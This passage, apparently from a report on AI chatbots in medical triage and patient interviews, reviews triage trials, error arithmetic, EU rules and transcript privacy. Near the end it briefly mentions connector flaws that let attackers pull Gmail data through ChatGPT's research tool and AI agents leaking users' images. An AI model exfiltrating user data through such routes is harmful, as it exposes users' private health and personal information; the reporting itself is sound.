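Tests of newer models often leave this question open because they have no human users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) evaluated nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which it describes as the free models laypeople are most likely to use for self-diagnosis. One of the nine, Qwen3.5-27B, also played the patient every time. Using the same simulated patient makes the nine models easier to compare, but it can't show how well people would do with any of them.

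A much larger trial in China, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It randomly assigned them to use either DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, or a search engine, according to Veeva's entry for the trial. The researchers planned to compare participants' answers with their first guesses, the model's answers when working alone, and doctors' decisions. Recording first guesses is useful because it can separate what people learned from the chatbot from what they already knew, whereas the Oxford researchers could compare only the groups.

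### Chatbots that were not built to interview

The chatbots in the Oxford trial were general-purpose products, and the participants decided what to tell them. The result is therefore limited to user-led conversations, but most people's conversations with consumer chatbots at the time were of this kind. AMIE or SymptomAI might have done better under the same conditions. According to The Star, Bean says that users should not have to find the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

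Some of the researchers' public claims go beyond their data. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Payne says that AI is not ready to take on the role of the physician, and Bean and colleagues write on their project page that chatbots "still make terrible doctors". The doctors in the trial wrote the cases and reference answers, but did not try to help any participant. A doctor would probably have asked the second headache patient when the pain began, but the trial did not measure how often doctors would have asked such questions, what participants would have told them, or how many would have followed their advice. Measuring this would have required a fifth group, in which participants described the same cases to a doctor by text chat.

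## Judging how urgently a patient needs care

Participants in the Oxford trial often misjudged how soon the patient in their case needed help, and so did the chatbots when they worked alone. A system can be good at diagnosis and bad at triage, or the reverse, because a diagnosis names the most likely cause, while a triage decision depends on what would happen if the patient waited. Even an unlikely cause can therefore determine how urgently the patient needs care. Reflux may well be the best guess for the man with indigestion, but he needs care the same day because the pain he gets on the stairs might come from his heart.

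Suppose p is the probability that a patient has an emergency, H is the harm of making an emergency patient wait, and C is the cost of an unnecessary urgent visit. Urgent care is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, urgent care is justified when the probability of an emergency is above 1/51, or just under 2%. A dangerous cause with a probability of 2% therefore justifies urgent care, even though it hardly affects a diagnostic score. Two doctors who agree on every probability can still give different advice if they weigh the two kinds of mistake differently.

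### A thousand patients and fifty emergencies

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of triage because most patients do not have an emergency. Suppose 1,000 patients use an agent and 50 of them have an emergency. The agent catches 90% of the emergencies and correctly clears 80% of the other patients.

- Emergencies caught: 90% of 50 = 45, so the agent misses 5.
- Other patients sent to urgent care: 20% of 950 = 190.
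- Everyone sent to urgent care: 45 + 190 = 235, of whom 45 (19%) need it.

The agent judges 45 emergencies and 760 other patients correctly, so its overall accuracy is 80.5%. An agent that told all 1,000 patients to wait would be 95% accurate but miss every emergency. The share of cleared patients who have no emergency can be just as misleading. It is 99.3% for the 765 patients the first agent clears, even though that agent misses one emergency in ten.

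A developer can make the agent more cautious, so that it misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms. If it caught 98% of emergencies but cleared only 60% of the other patients, it would miss one emergency instead of five and send 190 more people to urgent care unnecessarily. A crowded emergency department and a phone service with spare appointments might reasonably choose different levels of caution. The results also depend on how common emergencies are among users. In a consumer app where only five people in 1,000 have an emergency, the original agent would send about 204 of the 1,000 to urgent care, and four or five of them would need it.

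Because emergencies are rare, it is also hard to test how well an agent catches them. If a study followed 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had emergencies, and the agent caught 45, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 79% to 96%. Researchers who use written cases can include as many emergencies as they like.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that gives health guidance and suggests how soon to see a clinician, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as vital signs or laboratory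 results. The researchers made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, and whether the message mentioned somebody else's opinion or an obstacle to care, such as limited insurance. This produced 960 responses.

Three doctors independently chose the right level of care for each case from clinical guidelines and their own experience, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). For half of the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, with these results:

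| Right level of care | Cases | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health's responses under-triaged patients 9% of the time across all four levels of urgency, but more than half the time in emergencies. It was also too cautious with most people who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. When the doctors would have accepted either an appointment within 48 hours or an emergency visit, it chose the appointment 72.7% of the time.

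The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from just two patients, a 36-year-old with worsening asthma and a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no errors. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often real users would get dangerous advice, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. The contrast between the sets is more informative, because ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but had trouble when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

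The ketoacidosis case also shows that a chatbot can identify a condition correctly and still misjudge its urgency. When ChatGPT Health's triage was wrong, it had typically recognized early or mild ketoacidosis but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

### What extra information changed

Adding vital signs, test results and examination findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Patients who were not very ill benefited most, with over-triage of people who could stay at home falling from 95.3% to 34.4%. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference of three responses in 32 that could easily be chance. But all five ketoacidosis errors came from the version with laboratory results, and several explanations called normal potassium and creatinine reassuring.

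In cases with two acceptable answers, adding someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", increased shifts to a different level of urgency from 3.3% of responses to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues write in their abstract that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and eight of the 40 occurred without any such remark. In urgent and emergency cases with one right answer, the remarks had no significant effect, and neither did race, sex or obstacles to care. However, the data are compatible with under-triage being anywhere from 14 percentage points more common for Black patients than for white patients to 8 points less common.

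ChatGPT Health can also show a banner with a link to a suicide helpline. The researchers ran 14 cases of suicidal thoughts 16 times each, and the banner appeared in only four of the cases. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when the message included normal test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, that pattern depends on a single scenario, and two similar scenarios in which the patient had not thought of a method never triggered the banner. The evidence that the banner appears inconsistently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it appears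 more reliably for patients who have not thought of a method.

### OpenAI's objection and a retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far.

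The objection has some merit, because the researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. However, asking more questions probably wouldn't have led it to the right answer in the asthma case. In 13 of the 28 errors, the message already gave the patient's oxygen level, carbon dioxide level and peak flow (how fast the patient could breathe out). Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would supply less information than this, so the tool is unlikely to do better with them.

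In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), including Enrico Coiera, one of the critics of Babylon's claims, tested how much the test format mattered. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They presented the cases in the original wording or rewritten in a patient's voice, and had the models answer with a letter or in their own words.

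| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable triage, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice, own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the same patient's message, under-triage was 20.8% when the chatbot answered with a letter and 50.0% when it answered in its own words. In the two symptom-only emergencies, the free answers told the patient to be seen that day, and often to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scale has no same-day level, so the two language models that graded the answers put this advice under "24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report.

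With the original prompt, the six models still under-triaged the symptom-only asthma case in eight of 12 runs, so the format does not fully explain the results. A doctor who audited a sample of the answers doubted that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay. The auditor's doubt is reasonable for the version in which the patient only reports wheezing and can speak in full sentences, but it is harder to defend for the version with a raised carbon dioxide level, which can mean that breathing is about to fail.

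The retest also doesn't show that the six models are safer than ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the plainest variant of each case, and ChatGPT Health had made one error on those four emergency messages, too small a sample to distinguish its error rate from 16.7%. The researchers also withdrew their paper's earlier claim that natural conversation corrects triage errors, after this larger test suggested the opposite. They now want tests in which the model can ask questions and the patient's answers follow a fixed script. Such a test would show whether the model asks for the fact that determines urgency, but not whether a frightened person would act on advice full of conditions.

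### Newer models

In newer models, overall error rates still understate how often high-risk cases are under-triaged. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) scored 150 responses to respiratory scenarios from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In each model's 50 responses to high-risk scenarios, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is four responses, so its true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

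OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than older models did, and fewer than physicians who had unlimited time to write answers to the same conversations. Other physicians graded the answers. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, and it covered health conversations in general, so it does not establish how many emergencies the model would miss. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, was more cautious. Caution can also lead to unnecessary visits, like the 190 in the earlier example.

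### An online urgent care clinic

Cedars-Sinai Connect is an online clinic that a Los Angeles hospital group set up with the company K Health. Software interviews each patient in a structured chat, asking about 25 questions in five minutes, and then a doctor sees the patient by video. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared the software's advice with the doctors' decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024. The software combined several machine-learning models, trained on a telehealth clinic's records, with rules from medical guidelines and information from the patient's own record, so it was not a pure language model.

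The comparison was retrospective, based on visits that had already taken place. The software and the doctor agreed on the diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals in 56.8% of visits. Four experienced doctors then rated every visit where the two disagreed and a sample of the rest. At least two of them rated each visit.

| Rating (weighted to all 461 visits) | AI | Treating doctors |
|---|---|---|
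| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The raters scored the AI and the doctor equally in 67.9% of visits, the AI higher in 20.8% and the doctor higher in 11.3%. Much of the AI's lead had little to do with urgency. Urinary complaints were about a fifth of the visits but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the AI's net advantage, and a typical fault in these visits was that the doctor did not order urine tests for a recurrent infection.

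The most relevant evidence on triage comes from the raters' reasons in 111 disagreements where they judged the AI's advice, the doctor's or both to be inadequate or worse. In 15.2% of these, the doctor failed to refer a patient who needed to be seen in person, and the AI made the same mistake in 5.9%. In another 8.0%, the AI sent someone to an emergency department unnecessarily, such as a healthy young person with COVID-19. The doctors did better when patients changed their story between the chat and the video call.

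The results leave out the patients whose urgency was hardest to judge. When the software estimates a mid-range probability that a patient needs an emergency department, it suggests that the doctor consider a referral and gives no other advice. The researchers excluded the 133 visits where this happened, out of 639 eligible visits with complete records.

The raters could also tell which advice came from the AI. They read transcripts instead of watching the videos, so they could not see what the treating doctor had seen. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped conduct the ratings. The treating doctors could scroll down to see the AI's advice, but nobody knows how often they read it, and the researchers did not follow the patients afterwards. The study suggests that such software can remind doctors of tests and referrals they would otherwise skip, but its evidence on emergencies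 is much weaker.

### Emergency patients and emergency doctors

*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* (2023) used the cases of 37 real emergency department patients. The researchers compared advice from two versions of ChatGPT and two symptom checkers with the judgement of three emergency physicians, and counted how often the advice matched that of at least two physicians.

| Triage of 37 patients | Agreed with physicians | Unsafe |
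|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 76% | 22% |
| WebMD | 70% | 19% |
| Ada | 62% | 14% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 59% | 41% |

Ada and ChatGPT 3.5 agreed with the physicians about equally often, but ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice to three times as many patients as Ada did. ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the physicians most often but was not the safest. With only 37 patients, ChatGPT 4.0's rate of unsafe advice could be anywhere from about 11% to 37%. Both versions of ChatGPT are also very old now.

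The physicians' judgement was the reference standard, so the study could not detect physicians' mistakes. The ChatGPT Health test had the same limitation, and no doctor or nurse triaged its cases for comparison. ChatGPT Health's 48.4% is not comparable with the 66% of critically ill patients whom the Californian triage nurses recognised, because the nurses saw real people and the researchers judged the nurses by what happened to those patients later. A fair comparison would have an agent and a nurse independently assess the same patients on arrival, and would score both against the patients' later treatment.

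### What a text chat leaves out

Staff judge urgency from the chief complaint, vital signs and their own observations, as Sorin and Klang point out. A nurse at the desk can see that a patient is grey or sweating, and can measure blood pressure and oxygen within a minute. A text agent has only what the patient types. The sickest patients may be the least able to type, and confused patients may not report their confusion.

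A chatbot can ask questions that partly substitute for an examination, such as whether the patient can finish a sentence without stopping for breath. These questions help, but the answers can be falsely reassuring. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason not to hurry. Some patients could also report readings from a thermometer, glucose meter or blood pressure cuff at home, but in the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, only 9% of the free-text answers included a request for a measurement before giving a decision. Video would supply some of the missing information. Doctors at the K Health clinic corrected the software when they could see a burst blood vessel in an eye or thrush in a mouth.

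Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who helped lead the Boston study of AMIE, discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies, according to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). The Boston study included no emergency patients.

### Acting on an urgent answer

Patients will sometimes report an emergency halfway through a chatbot's interview. Sorin and Klang want each service to specify in advance which answers staff must review, who receives them and how. Patients should be able to reach staff directly at any point, and to get urgent attention without finishing the interview or approving its summary. If a patient reports that a symptom has worsened in the waiting room, the update should go to whoever is responsible for reassessing them, because a separate chat history might go unread.

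The agent might learn about the stairs from its sixth question to the man with indigestion. It could then skip the questions about coffee, send his exact words to the nurse on duty, and tell him to stay where staff can see him. If the nurse did not acknowledge the message within a few minutes, the system could alert a second person. This would not work if he were typing at home at night, days before his appointment. The agent would then have to tell him plainly to seek emergency care and give him the right local number, and the clinic would need a way to find out whether he sought care.

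Staff can handle only so many false alarms. If the agent in the earlier example alerted a nurse about all 235 patients, about four in five alerts would be for people without an emergency, and a busy nurse might start to ignore the alerts. A service could interrupt staff only for a short list of dangerous answers and put less certain cases in a queue for prompt review. K Health's design instead leaves the decision to a doctor, whom every patient sees anyway, but this is safe only if the doctor is available soon.

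### The EU rule on emergency triage

The EU's AI Act classes systems that triage emergency patients, evaluate emergency calls or dispatch ambulances as high-risk, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, register the system and undergo independent assessment, as RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Pinsent Masons.

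It is less clear which chatbots the rule will cover. Draft guidelines from the European Commission give examples, but these are not meant to be a complete list. Osborne Clarke reports that the guidelines count software that sets the order of patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no formal clinical assessment, and exclude tools for managing appointments. A chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis could also be covered. The rule applies to systems intended for triage, and OpenAI says that it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment. A general consumer chatbot might therefore not be covered, even though people use it to decide whether to call an ambulance. A hospital's interview agent would be much more likely to be covered if its answers changed who was seen first.

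## Privacy of the interview record

An interview agent can produce very accurate conclusions from what patients say while the people who run it handle patients' information badly. Privacy concerns who receives that information, for what purpose and how long they keep it.

An agent's accuracy doesn't show whether a clinic respects patients' privacy, and a more accurate agent wouldn't stop a clinic from selling transcripts. Suppose two clinics use the same agent, and a man with indigestion gives it the same answers at both. Each time, the agent correctly advises same-day care. The first clinic sends the transcript to his doctor and deletes it after a month. The second does the same but also sells the transcript to an advertising company.

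A chatbot that interviews patients better also collects more sensitive information. If it suspects that a man has angina, it should ask whether he takes sildenafil (Viagra), because combining it with nitrates, a common treatment for angina, can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. His answer makes the treatment safer but also adds an embarrassing detail to the transcript. The transcript also describes his father's heart disease, though nobody asked his father's permission. In the Kyoto simulation study, a detailed prompt combined with reasoning brought out far more of the family history than a minimal prompt did. Doctors would welcome the extra history, but it also puts far more information about patients' relatives on file.

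### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory that makes this argument more exact in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). In her view, privacy is not the same as secrecy, since a patient wants the doctor to know about the sildenafil. What matters is that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. She describes each flow by five features, shown here for the man's interview:

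- the subject, or whom the information is about (the man and, in places, his father)
- the sender (the man)
- the recipient (his doctor)
- the type of information (symptoms, medicines and habits)
- the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle (in confidence, for his treatment)

Changing one of the five features, which do not include accuracy, can breach the norms even if the other four stay the same. For example, the doctor changes the recipient by forwarding the man's history to someone else. Sending it to a heart specialist fits what patients expect of medicine, but sending it to his employer does not.

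Accuracy matters at a later step, in deciding whether a new flow of information is justified. Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow can break with custom if it serves the aims of the setting better than the old one did. Patients did not traditionally tell their symptoms to software, but if a chatbot reliably detected emergencies, that would be a good reason to let them. This reason covers only the flow that the patient's care requires, not the use of the transcript to choose advertisements.

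Training a future model on the transcript is a harder case because it could improve care for other patients. Teaching hospitals have long used patients' records for research, so medicine already has norms for this, including ethics review and, often, the patient's consent. A company that wants the same benefit has a reasonable claim to the data only if it accepts similar conditions. The theory is less useful for consumer chatbots, which are too new to have settled norms. People typing about chest pain may disagree about whether the chatbot is more like a search engine or a doctor.

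### The transcripts in Boston

In the Boston study of AMIE, patients gave written consent and signed an authorisation under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They also received an information sheet stating that declining to take part would not affect their care. A hospital doctor watched each chat, and the patient's clinician received the transcript. Brodeur and colleagues report that the hospital kept the transcripts temporarily in its own secure cloud storage. A member of the hospital's team then removed identifying details from every transcript by hand. Adam Rodman, who is affiliated with both the hospital and Google, checked the edited transcripts before the hospital sent them to Google for analysis.

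The team followed HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method, which requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and dates more precise than a year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. Once data meet this standard, HIPAA no longer restricts their use.

Removing identifying details by hand works for 100 transcripts but would be difficult to scale up. Suppose each transcript contains ten such details and a careful reader misses one detail in 100. The reader would miss about ten across 100 transcripts, and if a second reader caught nine of those, one would reach the developer. At the same error rates, about 1,000 details would reach the developer from 100,000 transcripts. Safe Harbor also leaves most of the patient's story intact, so an unusual illness or accident might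 identify the patient to a neighbour even without a name.

The team removed the identifiers only after the chat, so a Gemini model had to process the patient's words as typed. Brodeur and colleagues' account of data security describes the stored transcripts, but not where the model ran or whether the computers running it kept a copy. A hospital considering such an agent would need to know both.

### The same words in ChatGPT

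If the man described his indigestion to ChatGPT at home, the information would be handled differently. ChatGPT Health, whose triage advice the Mount Sinai researchers tested, has since become Health in ChatGPT. It lets users in the United States connect their medical records and data from Apple Health or its Android equivalent. Users can also ask health questions without connecting anything.

OpenAI changed its terms for health conversations during 2026. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space for these conversations. According to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside that space, so in July OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any chat. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November, gives the current terms.

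| | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Separate health space | Any chat | Any chat |
| Whether OpenAI may train models on conversations that use them | No | No, whatever the user's setting | Yes, unless the user turns training off |
| Where memories of health conversations can appear | Separate health space | Other chats | Other chats |

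OpenAI still promises not to train its models on synced records. But a conversation about a blood test can reveal everything sensitive in the result, so the promise now protects much less than it did in July. OpenAI says it uses these conversations to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. A user who relied on the July announcement and never checked again would be wrong about how those conversations could be used. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

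The default for reading records has changed too. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected records. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* now gives the default as "Allow low-risk actions", which is looser than the setting for reading alone. Users can still choose to be asked every time.

OpenAI encrypts all chats and adds further protection for connected health data. If a user disconnects their medical records, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT repeated from the records in a chat stays until the user deletes that chat. OpenAI then takes up to 30 days to delete it. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company does not delete chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account, and it can keep data longer for security or legal reasons.

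Authorised OpenAI employees and outside contractors may read chats to investigate abuse or security problems, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had paid contractors to read conversations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*. On its general help page, OpenAI asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", which is hard to avoid when describing symptoms to a health assistant.

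ChatGPT can act through other services the user has linked. In OpenAI's example, it might send a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data. OpenAI says extra safeguards check whether such sharing matches the request, and that ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm it.

Each service connected to a chatbot gives attackers another way in. Researchers at the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that could have let attackers take data from linked Gmail accounts. OpenAI fixed it on 3 September 2025, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Radware later found a flaw involving ChatGPT's memory and connected services, which OpenAI fixed in December 2025. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) also lists actual thefts, but the entry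 is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence that any took place.

**Legal demands.** OpenAI may disclose data when the law requires it, or when the company believes in good faith that the law does. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats that it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat reported that the order also covered temporary chats. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the duty ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still held some data from April to September of that year. A user who missed OpenAI's public explanation of the order on 5 June 2025 could have deleted a conversation about an illness that summer and wrongly assumed that it would be gone within 30 days.

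OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an "AI privilege" for conversations with chatbots, like the one for what people tell a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege might limit courts' demands for the conversations, but it would not affect whether the company uses them to train models or lets staff read them. Hospital records are also open to legal demands, since HIPAA allows hospitals to disclose them under a court order and in several other circumstances.

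### Which US law applies

Whether HIPAA applies to health information depends on who holds it. The law covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and "business associates" that handle patient data for them. It therefore covers the transcripts the Boston hospital held. It does not cover what a consumer tells Health in ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not offer the contract that would make it a business associate for that product. For clinics, OpenAI sells separate versions that support HIPAA compliance, such as ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose conversations it does not train on by default. The man could therefore give the same answers to two OpenAI products and have different legal protection, depending on whether he or his clinic had opened the account.

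Medical records can also leave HIPAA's protection at the patient's request. The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law, gives patients the right to move their electronic records into outside apps, as the email company Paubox explains. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, warned that sharing records with ChatGPT Health "would remove" HIPAA's protection from them. This applies to the copy that OpenAI receives, but the hospital's original stays protected. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she adds that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time. The changes between January and November support her point about the terms.

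The first point is too strong, because other laws apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a privacy promise. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that quietly loosening their terms and applying the change to data already collected could break the law. That warning may matter for conversations users had after OpenAI's July promise, because the November notice does not treat older conversations separately. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers health apps outside HIPAA, requires companies to tell users when someone obtains their health records without authorisation, and it counts a company's own unauthorised sharing as a breach. A service that combines medical records with fitness data for the user probably falls under the rule.

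State laws add more direct limits, so the man's rights depend partly on where he lives. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before they collect consumer health data beyond what the requested service needs, and a signed authorisation before they sell it. Individuals can sue under the act, while only the state can enforce a similar law in Nevada. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that both laws may apply to Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* lists 19 other states with broader consumer privacy laws as of February 2026.

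### How European law differs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data whether a hospital or a chatbot company holds them. It prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, and another applies when the person explicitly consents to a stated purpose. A setting that allows chats to be used for training would not count as explicit consent if it is on by default. The GDPR also limits how long companies may keep data and gives people a right to have them erased, with exceptions. The UK kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

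American and European law treat coded data differently. HIPAA no longer protects a transcript that meets its Safe Harbor standard, while under the GDPR a transcript with the name replaced by a code is still personal data for whoever holds the key. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this difference in September 2025, when it ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

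OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK in January, and Health in ChatGPT is still limited to US users. But Europeans can type their symptoms into ordinary ChatGPT, which has a separate European privacy policy. Europe's stricter law is therefore better at keeping their medical records out of ChatGPT than at keeping out what they say about their health.

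In 2017, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law by giving Google's DeepMind, the company behind AMIE, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. The Commissioner found that patients would not reasonably have expected this use and had not been told enough about it, and the ruling did not depend on how well the app detected kidney injury.

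### Exposures and enforcement

The enforcement case closest to interview agents involves BetterHelp, an online counselling service. Its questionnaire for new users included questions about depression, suicidal thoughts and medicines. The FTC alleged in 2023 that BetterHelp had promised to keep this information private but shared users' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. Even if the questionnaire matched users with suitable therapists, they had answered it to get therapy, and the alleged sharing for advertising broke the terms on which they gave their answers.

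In June 2020, Babylon, the London symptom-checker company, accidentally gave a user of its doctor's-appointment app access to recordings of other patients' video consultations. Babylon blamed a software error. The recordings were of consultations with human doctors, so the fault lay in how the company stored and displayed them, not in its chatbot.

General chatbots have leaked conversations and images too. Belanger (2025), in *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet*, reported that very personal ChatGPT conversations had been appearing for months in a Google tool that website managers use to monitor search traffic. Barrett reports that OpenAI's AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images in 2026. Neither account concerns Health in ChatGPT. But since July, users have been able to discuss their medical records anywhere in ChatGPT, so a fault in the general product is more likely to expose health information.

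### Clinics leak as well

Chatbots can leak patient data, but so can clinics and the companies that handle their records. In 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a US company that processes insurance claims and is covered by HIPAA, and the breach affected about 190 million people. In 2022, the news site The Markup tested the websites of 100 leading American hospitals and found that 33 had a tracker that sent data to Facebook when a visitor clicked to schedule an appointment. HIPAA lets regulators punish a hospital that fails to protect data, but it does not make the hospital's computers secure.

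Some people may also tell a machine things they would hide from a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had participants talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person was controlling it, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. If patients behave the same way, a chatbot might record drinking or sexual problems that a doctor would miss. That would benefit their care, but it would also make the record more damaging if it leaked. Patients may be less willing to talk once they understand that employees could read the conversation, so an honest privacy notice might reduce the benefit. Patients' ratings of confidentiality can't establish whether the record is private, because patients cannot see where the transcript goes.

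### Safeguards and their gaps

A clinic can keep the interview away from outside companies by running the model on its own computers. The Kyoto study used Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough for this. With local processing, the developer and its contractors don't receive the record, and the developer can't use it for training. The clinic still has to protect the record from hackers and curious staff and answer legal demands. A small model may also interview less well than the best commercial ones, so it could miss some patients' symptoms.

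Keeping transcripts only briefly limits how much a thief or a court can obtain. A clinic could delete the transcript once the doctor has confirmed the history, but copies may survive in emails and in the medical record, and the New York Times case shows that a court can suspend deletion. Deleting transcripts also makes errors harder to find. Sorin and Klang want clinicians to be able to check an unclear phrase in the summary against the patient's own answer, which requires the transcript. A clinic could keep a small sample of transcripts for longer, with patients' permission, and delete the rest.

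Sorin and Klang also recommend telling patients who can read the conversation, how long the service stores it and whether anyone may reuse it. They want services to obtain separate consent before using identifiable transcripts to train a model. The man could then share his history with his doctor without letting the company train on it, which an all-or-nothing form does not allow. The recommendation does not cover transcripts that no longer identify anyone, or relatives such as his father. Consent is also difficult to withdraw, because a company can delete a transcript but cannot easily remove what a trained model has learned from it. People who feel ill in a waiting room may agree without reading the form, so refusing should be as easy as agreeing and should not affect their care.

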